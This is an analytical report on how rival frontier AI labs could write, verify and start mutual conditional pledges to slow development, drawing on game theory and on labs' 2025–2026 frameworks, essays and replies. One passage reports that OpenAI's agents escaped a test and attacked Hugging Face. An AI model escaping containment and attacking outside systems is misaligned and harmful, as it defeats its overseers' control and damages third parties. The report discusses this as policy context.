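# Mutual Conditional Pledges Among Rival AI Labs: How They Could Be Written, Checked and Enforced

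## What is a mutual conditional pledge, and why would rival labs want one?

A mutual conditional pledge is a promise that binds each party only once specified rivals have made the same promise. In artificial intelligence, the parties would be frontier labs, the companies whose models are among the most capable. They would promise restraint, such as training new models more slowly or holding a model back until it passes certain tests.

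The idea responds to a complaint from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international means of slowing development, and according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, they said that competitive pressure stops any one lab from slowing down alone. Appeals to conscience have a poor record against that pressure. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recalls a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused because, Felstead argues, none could be confident the others would follow. Several labs have since said that they would slow down if their rivals verifiably did so,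 but in early December 2026 there were still "no new laws, no real enforcement", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report.

### Four kinds of promise

Labs make several sorts of promise about safety, and the differences lie in what switches each one on. The sample sentences below are invented.

| Kind of promise | What it depends on | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pledge | Nothing: it holds whatever rivals do | "We will start no larger training run before January." |
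| If-then commitment | What the lab's own model can do | "If our model can guide a novice to a biological weapon, we will not release it without tested safeguards." |
| Escape clause | Whether a rival is less careful | "We may relax this limit if a rival releases a comparable model without one." |
| Mutual conditional pledge | Whether named rivals have made the same promise | "We will start no larger training run before January, provided that labs B, C, D and E sign this promise too." |

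Labs already have plenty of practice with if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through one in detail, covering the risk that a model gives expert-level advice on producing weapons. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have a framework of this type, and *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) finds that all three share the same basic structure, with capability thresholds that call for stronger protections. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. These commitments cover only a lab's own conduct, so a lab can keep them fully whatever its competitors do.

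An escape clause is easy to mistake for a mutual conditional pledge because it also mentions competitors. But a lab with an escape clause is restricted from the start and released if a rival is careless, while a lab that makes a mutual conditional pledge is not restricted until its rivals sign too.

Zach Stein-Perlman made an early proposal for such pledges at AI Lab Watch, a site that scores labs and lists their commitments. He wrote that some measures would be good if every frontier lab took them, but would be ineffective and a burden for a lab acting alone. For those measures, he proposed that a lab commit to act if it gets assurance that all the other frontier labs will too, and that it explain how it could get that assurance. The explanation matters as much as the promise, because a lab would never have to act on a condition that nobody could confirm.

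### Wanting a rule and not following it alone

A company may sincerely ask for a limit that it could adopt alone but has not. The economist Thomas Schelling described the same situation in ice hockey. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with a 1969 Newsweek story, written shortly after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. Players told the magazine that they skated without helmets out of vanity, fear of ridicule, or a belief that helmets would put them at a disadvantage. One said that it was foolish to go without a helmet but that he did so "because the other guys don't", and that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Don Awrey, shaken by the sight of Green, announced that he would wear one from then on, but Schelling notes that television viewers in Boston could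 see he did not.

When players voted in secret ballots, they almost always favoured a rule that required helmets, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005). They wanted to wear helmets, but any player who did so alone would have been at a disadvantage. They waited a long time for the rule. According to EconPort, a university teaching site, team owners worried that players who all looked alike would be harder to market, and the change came in the 1979–80 season.

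Schelling also noticed that a player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball batter timid for wearing the one his league requires. Similarly, a lab that slows down alone may look to investors as if it has fallen behind, while a lab that slows down under a shared pledge can cite the pledge as its reason. Hockey players had a league that could make the rule, but rival labs have none and would have to bind one another.

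### The five-lab game

Suppose each of five identical labs must either race or restrain itself. Restraint subtracts 3 from a lab's own payoff but adds 1 to every lab's payoff, including its own, because each lab that holds back makes a shared disaster a little less likely. The table shows one lab's payoff for each possible number of other labs that restrain themselves.

| Other labs that restrain | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
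|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This lab races | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| This lab restrains | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In every column, a lab gets 2 more by racing than by restraining itself. A lab that restrains itself gives up 3 and gets back only 1, because the total benefit of 5 is split equally among the five labs. Each lab therefore does best to race whatever it expects the others to do, so all five race and each ends with 0. If all five restrained themselves, each would get 2. A lone restrainer gets −2 and a lone racer gets 4.

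This is a prisoner's dilemma because each lab has a choice that is best for it whatever the others do, but all the labs are worse off if they all make that choice than if none did. Schelling's version for many players adds a number, k, which is the size of the smallest group that gains by cooperating even when everyone else refuses. Here k is 4, because three restrained labs only break even, while four gain 1 each. The lab that stays outside the group of four gains 4.

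Now suppose each lab can sign a pledge that says "I restrain only if all of you do". If all five sign, the pledge takes effect and each gets 2. If even one refuses, it doesn't take effect, all race, and each gets 0. A lab that refuses is therefore sure of 0, while a lab that signs gets either 2 or 0. Provided the others keep their word, signing never leaves a lab worse off, because it can no longer end up with −2 by restraining alone. Nor can a lab still get 4 by holding out while the others restrain. Schelling lists the ways out of problems like this one as coercion, enforceable contract, centralised choice, or some way to make everybody's choice conditional on everybody else's. A mutual conditional pledge is an attempt at the last of these.

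The condition removes the fear of being the only lab to show restraint at the outset, but it leaves two problems. First, although signing is safe, a lab that expects the others to refuse has no reason to sign, so somebody still has to get the signing started. Second, once all five have signed, a lab that races in secret gets 4 instead of 2, so the temptation to cheat is as large as before.

### Would the labs restrain if they were sure of each other?

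The prisoner's dilemma may be too pessimistic a model of the race between labs. The race may instead be an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if sure that the others will. In that case, labs race because they don't trust each other to hold back, even though they would all be better off holding back.

A small change to the five-lab game produces one. Suppose that if any lab races, the resulting danger gives every lab an expected loss of 3. Five restrained labs still get 2 each. A lone racer now gets 4 − 3 = 1, which is less than the 2 it would get by restraining. But if every other lab races, a lab gets −5 by restraining and −3 by racing. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where all labs restrain and one where all race, and no lab would do better by leaving either alone.

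How much trust a lab needs depends on the size of that loss. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, give the general condition for two companies. Call the chance that the other side cooperates *p*. Cooperation makes sense when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*,

where *a* is the payoff when both cooperate, *b* the payoff from cooperating alone, *c* the payoff from defecting alone and *d* the payoff when both defect. To carry this over to five labs, assume for simplicity that the other four either all restrain or all race. In the original game the condition becomes 4*p* − 2 > 4*p*, which no amount of trust can satisfy. With a shared loss of X whenever anyone races, it becomes *p* > 2/X. A loss of 3 calls for more than two-thirds confidence in the others. A loss of 10 calls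 for only one-fifth.

Which game the labs are in therefore depends largely on the size of the shared danger relative to the prize for racing alone. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result in a much richer model. Two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety advances at a fixed pace, and whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a single number for the danger of continuing to race from the point where capability and safety are level. In the model, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* is the speed of safety as a share of top development speed. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning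 that neither firm gains by changing its behavior alone, and lasting mutual pacing is not. If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

Between those values both are possible. In one worked example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard of 0.9 falls between them. The firms then face an assurance problem. Both would be better off pacing, but a firm with a small lead earns slightly less if it slows down against a determined racer (0.3396 per unit of its starting profit) than if it races at once (0.3448).

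In a third possible case, nobody wants a pledge. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs under which two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 a round and two who both develop safely earn 1. Game theorists call this a deadlock, and without a risk of disaster the players are right to race. Over a whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Once the risk built up over the race passes about 13 percent, both players expect more from mutual safety, and the deadlock becomes a dilemma.

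Speed of response matters as well as danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace in the middle range because each sees what the other is doing and can respond. If firms can keep new AI models internal for a while, pacing in that range survives only if the delay is short enough. With a longer delay, a firm can build up a lead before its rival finds out. Secrecy then brings back the prisoner's dilemma, and both firms end up racing although both would have preferred to pace.

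Sources disagree about which game the labs are playing. Axios called their position a classic prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counters that people overrate the prize for winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so racing may not benefit even the lab that does it. No one has measured the payoffs, and it seems safer to design for the prisoner's dilemma, which is the harsher case. Askell and colleagues explain that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but only some of the changes that solve a stag hunt would solve a prisoner's dilemma. A joint announcement might be enough for labs in a stag hunt, but it would not help the five labs in the table.

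### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues name five factors that favour cooperation, and each has a counterpart in the five-lab game. One is trust, or how likely a lab thinks the others are to restrain themselves. The other four are payoffs: a larger gain when all restrain (the 2), a smaller loss from restraining alone (the −2), a smaller prize for racing alone (the 4), and a worse result when everyone races (the 0). A conditional pledge directly reduces the loss from restraining alone. Inspection would increase trust, and penalties would reduce the prize for racing alone.

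The factors also reinforce one another. When a company shows what it is doing, rivals have more reason to trust it and are more likely to cooperate, which makes the company's own cooperation less risky. Suspicion builds in the same way. Cooperation is harder when the leading companies are closely matched, because any of them can take first place by speeding up slightly, and each knows that the others know this. However, the paper argues that one-off games like the five-lab game make cooperation look harder than it is, because companies deal with each other repeatedly, and the prospect of retaliation or reward can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt.

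### Where the model falls short

Giving five labs equal payoffs leaves out the fact that real labs are in different positions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may pause to let its rival catch up, but when safety has fallen far behind, waiting is no longer worthwhile and the leader keeps racing permanently. The follower races to catch up. A pledge that keeps every lab in its current position would suit the leader but might be unacceptable to the lab in fourth place.

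Labs also disagree about the danger. A lab that expects a large shared loss sees an assurance game, while one that puts the risk near zero sees a deadlock and no reason to sign. Askell and colleagues point out that even a cautious company has less reason to hold back if it doubts its rivals' caution. They also concede that real cooperation comes in degrees, that companies can fall short without meaning to, and that it may be unclear whether a company is living up to an agreement. The table leaves out these complications by assuming that each lab either races or restrains and that everyone can tell which.

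Anthropic's conduct in late 2026 doesn't fit the table well. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company delayed the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, without a matching promise from anyone. Smaller research runs continued. A lab presumably loses far less than 3 from a short, partial delay, and it benefits from making its models safer, so some restraint may be worthwhile without a pledge. The game describes restraint from which a lab would lose too much if it acted alone.

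The most serious omission is labs that never sign. Axios describes a fear among American labs and policymakers that slowing down would give the lead to China, where developers of freely downloadable models are closing the gap. If one such lab is added to the original game as a sixth player, the five signers still get 2 each. That is too high, because a real outsider takes customers and may cause the disaster by itself. In the assurance version, the sixth lab's racing makes everyone lose 3 whatever the signers do. Five restrained signers get −1 each, and one that breaks away gets 1, so a single determined outsider turns the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

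These payoffs count gains and losses to the labs but not to the public. Schelling observed that conspirators organising a monopoly face the same problem of holding one another to a disciplined choice. A price war also traps the companies in it, as Askell and colleagues note, but their customers benefit.

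## What have the labs actually promised on condition that rivals do the same?

Between 2025 and the end of 2026, three leading labs published texts that make their own caution depend on what their rivals do. Some allow a lab to relax its precautions if a rival is careless. In one, Anthropic forecasts that it would slow down if others did. None of the texts specifies both the rivals and the restraint.

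### Frameworks that depend on rivals

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework, a set of if-then commitments, in April 2025. In the announcement, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached four limits to this escape clause. It would first confirm that the risks had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

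The last limit prevents a downward spiral. If every lab adopted the same clause, the least careful lab could never use it, because no rival would have lower standards, and the others could never lower theirs to that lab's level. But the clause would not raise the least careful lab's standards.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless all the relevant organisations applied them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend" on whether those organisations adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, which is bound from the start but can loosen its rules, Google DeepMind left open whether it would be bound at all until others acted. This is closer to a mutual conditional pledge, but Google DeepMind did not commit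 to following the protocols if every other lab adopted them.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. Version 3, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

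A condition of that kind depends on Anthropic's position in the race, so rivals could bring about a pause at Anthropic only by falling behind, not by offering to pause too. The condition is also not met when the race is closest, which is when a lab is under the most pressure to cut corners.

### The June sentence

Four months later Anthropic published the closest thing to a mutual conditional pledge that any lab has written. Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, wrote an essay about AI systems that might soon design their own successors. According to Lawfare, they wrote that they expect Anthropic would "slow down or temporarily pause" if rivals "at or near the frontier" took the same step in a "verifiable" way.

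This sentence makes one developer's restraint depend on that of others, as a mutual conditional pledge should. But "expect" makes it a forecast, and a company whose forecast turns out wrong has not broken a promise. "Slow down or temporarily pause" could mean a week's delay or a complete halt. Clark and Favaro did not name the other developers or say how many would be enough. They insisted on verification but did not say who should do it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, they wanted labs to be able to check that rivals around the world had slowed, so that nobody could use the slowdown "to jump ahead in secret". Anthropic's institute would study the problem with others and "take actions" to help build a verification system, but they did not specify the actions.

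In July, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, and slowed its other development work, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. It is unclear whether Anthropic's expectation applied to this slowdown, because the June sentence doesn't specify whether it matters that only one frontier developer had slowed down, that it was repairing its own security, or that it had not asked anyone to join it.

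OpenAI had taken a different position in June. In a report published the day before Anthropic's essay, it argued that decisions about the pace of AI should not rest with "any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. A lab with this view can support a slowdown without promising to slow down if its rivals do.

### A petition that bound nobody

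Individual lab employees signed the July petition, "Pacing the Frontier", though it has since become known as a deal between companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* describes it as a statement that "the leading AI labs signed". The petition had 1,224 signers when thezvi reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers asked the United States government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not promise to do so themselves.

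The signatures are still some evidence of support inside the companies. An early count found 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and Google DeepMind, or about 10, 3 and 2 percent of their staff on LinkedIn. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Elon Musk's lab, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), was notably absent.

The signatories disagreed about what should follow. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted labs to work out voluntarily how to coordinate before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

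Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the petition as companies. OpenAI's endorsement contains a condition about the speed of AI progress, not about what rivals do. The company wrote that AI development might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it. It also wrote that it hoped to contribute to work led by the American government, which leaves the government to act first.

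### Three steps on 12 September

The lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety called on the labs to work together to remove the risk of a catastrophe, in a letter dated 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). Eight days later, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the most detailed proposal so far from the head of a lab. He argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He distinguished this from halting training and set out three steps.

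The first was embedded evaluators. Each frontier lab would give a team of outside assessors ongoing, employee-like access. The assessors would check whether the lab was keeping its commitments, report incidents, and help examine both finished models and their training. Amodei wrote, "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now," and called it the key to verifying any promise about pace.

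The second step was for the frontier labs of democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". According to Holland & Knight, the limits might apply to the computing power used in training, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. The law firm suggests that an agreement could, for example, require a model that shows a certain dangerous ability to pass agreed safety checks before its developer develops it further.

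Amodei did not expect the labs to do all of this by themselves. He wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging", and in a footnote he mentioned government mediation or waivers of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* adds that he did not think the government needed to take part in the labs' conversations, only to issue "a narrow waiver" for some of them. He also thought regulation would work better than agreement because it would reach "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

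The third step was coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, especially China's. Amodei ranked the possible agreements from easiest to hardest, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*: a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; tests before release; a speed limit on self-improving AI; and a full slowdown or pause.

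Until the third step succeeds, the second is limited. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies' lead over China, because after that Chinese projects would pull ahead. An agreement among American labs would therefore need a way to measure that lead and a rule for what to do as it shrank.

### What did the other three promise?

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. New York time that Saturday. An hour later Musk quoted it on X and wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said that the essay pointed towards the right path and that "the details need working through".

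Of the three, only Altman took on an obligation. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*, he called the embedded evaluators a great idea and added, "we will do the same". Musk's three-word reply does not commit SpaceXAI to anything. Hassabis offered something more concrete than praise by linking his answer to the plan he had published in July for an industry-wide standards body, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). But he did not say that Google DeepMind would admit evaluators.

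So Anthropic took the first step alone and OpenAI matched it within three hours. Nevertheless, the result was not a mutual conditional pledge. Amodei had already committed Anthropic before anyone replied, and Altman did not make OpenAI's promise depend on Anthropic's keeping its own. The two companies ended up with a pair of unilateral pledges that happen to have the same content. If one stops admitting evaluators, the other remains bound, which makes the pair sturdier than a conditional pledge in one respect. On the other hand, neither company can respond to the other's failure by withdrawing under agreed terms, so neither promise gives the other company a reason to behave. (The access that evaluators have received so far falls short of an employee's, according to thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.)

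The second and third steps had to wait for coordination. But Altman's next posts suggest that he had a different idea of pacing. He wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety work such as monitoring has significant costs, which he thought were well worth it. On this view, a slowdown is a by-product of precautions that each lab can and should take without waiting for its rivals. By contrast, a lab that alone accepted Amodei's limits on the rate of progress would give its rivals an advantage.

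This may be why the two men also differed over the law. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for "an antitrust exemption or legislation" before it began, while Amodei thought that some of the conversations he wanted would need a waiver. Both could be right, because labs can share methods for testing a model without agreeing on how fast to build the next one.

### Talks already under way

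On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told reporters in Washington that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the discussions dated from Hassabis's July proposal, so the three labs were talking well before Amodei's essay appeared. At that point only OpenAI had given this account, as the other two companies did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

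The labs' discussions seemed to concern cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow or halt development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) adds that the body was modelled on the American financial industry's own regulator, which oversees brokers and investment firms. Lehane had written earlier that month that OpenAI would pursue voluntary standards "with or without government support", though he saw them as adding to federal rules, not replacing them.

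The plan soon had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Their earlier effort to set up a body with the government had stalled. 李's Chinese account of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three labs to settle standards among themselves first.

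SAFA's planned work bears directly on conditional pledges. It would support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and work out how labs should carry out the safety promises they had already made voluntarily. That last task could make vague promises specific enough for outsiders to check. The planners had not decided who could join or whether SAFA would test models itself. They did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or most developers of freely downloadable models, unless those models became capable enough. Zuckerberg had meanwhile rejected joint safety standards, arguing that each company should answer for its own products.

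### Had anyone signed anything by December?

As of early December 2026, no two labs were publicly known to have signed an agreement to slow down. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, is a voluntary document about internal controls and outside audits. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes an antitrust complaint in which four customers of the labs claim that an agreement exists anyway. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' posts as acceptance, and call the deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Such a deal would be unusual, because the posts contain no figure, date or limit specifying how much a company should slow down.

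The slowdowns so far have not depended on a rival's promise. OpenAI held back training in the summer after its own agents escaped. Amodei presented Anthropic's six-week training delay as a step the company took on its own, in the hope that it would be useful to others (Hot Air, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also called the company's recent measures voluntary and unilateral.

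That second essay is also in tension with the June sentence, in which Amodei's colleagues expected Anthropic to slow down or temporarily pause if others verifiably did. In the essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He still favours slowing down, so only the pause is in doubt. The two positions are compatible if he meant only an indefinite pause, or one that some countries would ignore. But his reasons about benefits and safety would still apply if every developer in the world stopped. thezvi wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. Amodei's answer would help rivals judge how much of the June offer remains.

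### Six things a pledge needs

The table compares these texts on six elements that a complete pledge would contain. A dash marks an element found in neither the promise nor press accounts of it.

| Text | Named parties | Activation quorum | Defined obligation | Verification | Penalty | Exit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | — | One careless rival, which loosens the rules | Partly: stay stricter than that rival | Partly: OpenAI checks the facts itself | — | Yes: four limits on relaxing |
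| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | — | Partly: relevant organisations, no number | Partly: the framework's own protocols | — | — | — |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | — | — | Partly: no pause without a significant lead | — | — | — |
| Clark and Favaro's essay (June 2026) | Partly: developers "at or near the frontier" | — | Partly: slow down or pause, no amount | Partly: "verifiable", no checker | — | — |
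| "Pacing the Frontier" petition (July 2026) | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Amodei's first step (September 2026) | Anthropic alone | Not needed | Yes: admit embedded evaluators | Yes: the evaluators | — | — |
| Altman's reply (September 2026) | OpenAI alone | Not needed | Yes: the same | Yes: the same | — | — |
| Amodei's second step (September 2026) | Partly: frontier labs in democracies | — | Partly: standards and a limit on speed, no figure | Partly: the evaluators of the first step | — | — |
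| Musk's and Hassabis's replies (September 2026) | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Plan for SAFA (September 2026) | Yes: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | — | Partly: tests, incident reports and audits | Partly: accredited auditors | — | — |

None of these promises sets a penalty for breaking it. A lab that broke one would suffer bad publicity and perhaps the anger of its staff, but it would owe its rivals nothing. Only OpenAI has an exit rule, which sets the terms on which it may relax its own safeguards. No lab has said what it would do if a partner left a shared slowdown halfway through.

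The labs have also been less specific about speed than about other measures. The only fully defined obligation in the table is to admit embedded evaluators, and only the SAFA plan names more than one lab. A lab could admit evaluators, report every incident and pass every audit while still training new models as fast as before. The June essay and Amodei's second step do address speed, but neither specifies how much a lab would slow down.

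Some of the gaps have innocent explanations. A written pledge that specified how much a lab would slow down, and in return for what, would give an antitrust plaintiff better evidence than a post on X. The July signers also pointed out that the tools for pacing the whole frontier do not exist yet, and a lab can hardly name a checker before one has been set up.

The missing quorum is harder to excuse, because a lab needs no new technology to say which rivals' participation would be enough to trigger its promise. Without that list, even a sincere promise may never take effect. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind both slowed down, monitored by outside evaluators, Anthropic could still truthfully say that other developers near the frontier had not.

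## If everyone waits for everyone else, how does the pledge ever start?

Naming the rivals would not be enough to make Anthropic's June offer take effect. Suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published the same sentence, so that all three labs expected to slow down if the other two verifiably did. Each lab would have acted as it predicted if all three slowed down, but also if all three kept racing, since no lab's condition would then have been met. Because the labs are already racing, wording that fits both outcomes gives them no way to stop.

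Signing can stall in the same way. If lab A will sign only after lab B has, and B only after A has, neither will ever sign, even if both want the pledge. The proposal on AI Lab Watch is that labs should commit to act if they are assured that the others will too. It runs into this problem if the only assurance a lab will accept is that a rival has already bound itself.

Some conditional pledges can't all be kept at once. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two retailers who each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. Two labs that each promised to test new models for a week longer than the other would have the same problem.

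Their remedy is to make each promise depend on the other side's promise instead of on what the other side does. For labs, "we will slow down if B slows down" would become "we will slow down if B has signed this text". Before either lab slows down, anyone can check whether B has signed. Signing first is also safe if a signature has no effect until the other labs sign.

### Getting past the first signature

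The simplest method is for all the labs to sign at once. They agree on a text that binds nobody unless every lab signs, and their chief executives meet to sign it. If one backs out at the last minute, the others lose little. Kalai and colleagues describe a property sale that works in a similar way. Buyer and seller can each sign any contract in an estate agent's office, but the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. Without talking first, they would be unlikely to pick the same contract. Rival labs would also have to talk first, which would probably be harder for them than signing.

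A custodian, such as a law firm, makes the meeting unnecessary. Each lab signs when it is ready and sends its copy to the custodian, who releases all the copies together when the last one arrives, or destroys them if any is missing at the deadline. If the pledge fails, no rival or investor has to learn which labs were willing to slow down. Without a deadline, the last lab to sign could choose the moment that suited it best, perhaps long after the others' positions had changed.

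Both methods assume that the labs want the same partners. If they don't, a standing rule can sort out their conditions. Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, tests one in which each participant states how many others must take part before it will. The rule then selects the largest group in which everyone's condition holds. Suppose restraint would cost some labs more than others, and the five give these answers:

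| Lab | Other labs it requires |
|---|---|
| A | At least 1 |
| B | At least 2 |
| C | At least 2 |
| D | All 4 |
| E | Will not join on any terms |

We can find the largest group by starting with all five labs and striking out any whose condition fails. E goes first. That leaves four labs with three partners each, which is too few for D, so D goes too. A, B and C now have two partners each, which is enough for all three, so the pledge binds only them.

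Starting the count from five matters. A custodian who started from zero and waited for a lab willing to join alone would wait forever, because even A wants one partner. "Nobody joins" also meets every condition, so sincere offers can go unused. The rule avoids this by always picking the largest group in which every member's conditions are met.

A small change in one lab's condition can change the result for every lab. If D required only three partners, the pledge would bind four labs. If E instead set the same condition as D, it would bind all five. But if A, B and C each required three partners, the rule would strike out every lab. E has little reason to change its condition if its payoffs resemble those in the five-lab game, where a lab gets 3 by staying out while three others restrain themselves, but only 2 when all five do.

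The same method works for amounts of restraint. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) proposes that each country submit a schedule of how much it would do for each level of effort by the others. A central calculation then finds the largest combination that fits every schedule. Suppose lab A will delay its next training run by as many weeks as lab B does, up to six, and B will match A's delay, up to four. Both then delay by four weeks. The method works only if no lab offers less restraint when its rivals offer more.

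### What game theory proves, and what it assumes

Two players who meet only once in a prisoner's dilemma ordinarily both defect. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that they can cooperate if each submits a computer program to make the choice and the programs can read each other. His program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most the payoff for mutual defection and gains nothing by switching. With more than two players, all the others punish the one whose program differs.

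Kalai and colleagues extend the idea to any device that acts for a player and responds to the other player's device. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice, whatever the other spouse does. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they settle amicably.

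Their general result is called a folk theorem because many authors had known partial versions of it. In any two-player game with a finite number of choices, conditional commitments can sustain every achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. Players remain free not to commit. The same technique extends to larger groups if the players who punish a deviator can coordinate.

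These results show that a conditional pledge can hold, but not that labs will adopt one. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player gains by changing only its own program.

The proofs also rest on strong assumptions about commitments. Players cannot revoke a commitment once the game starts, and every other player's program or device can read it and respond to it. The player's own program or device then makes the choice, and the player cannot overrule it.

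A company's promise falls short on all three. The board that adopts a promise can repeal it, as Anthropic showed in February 2026 when it dropped its 2023 commitment to pause. Rivals can read the published text, but they cannot see the internal decisions that determine what the company does. The text also doesn't switch off any computers, so managers must choose to keep the promise every time they could train a larger model. Most corporate promises are only partly visible or settle only part of what a company does, and Kalai and colleagues leave open what players could achieve with such commitments.

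Earlier work on these games also neglected private information, according to *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*. That is a serious gap for labs, which don't know how advanced their rivals' unreleased models are.

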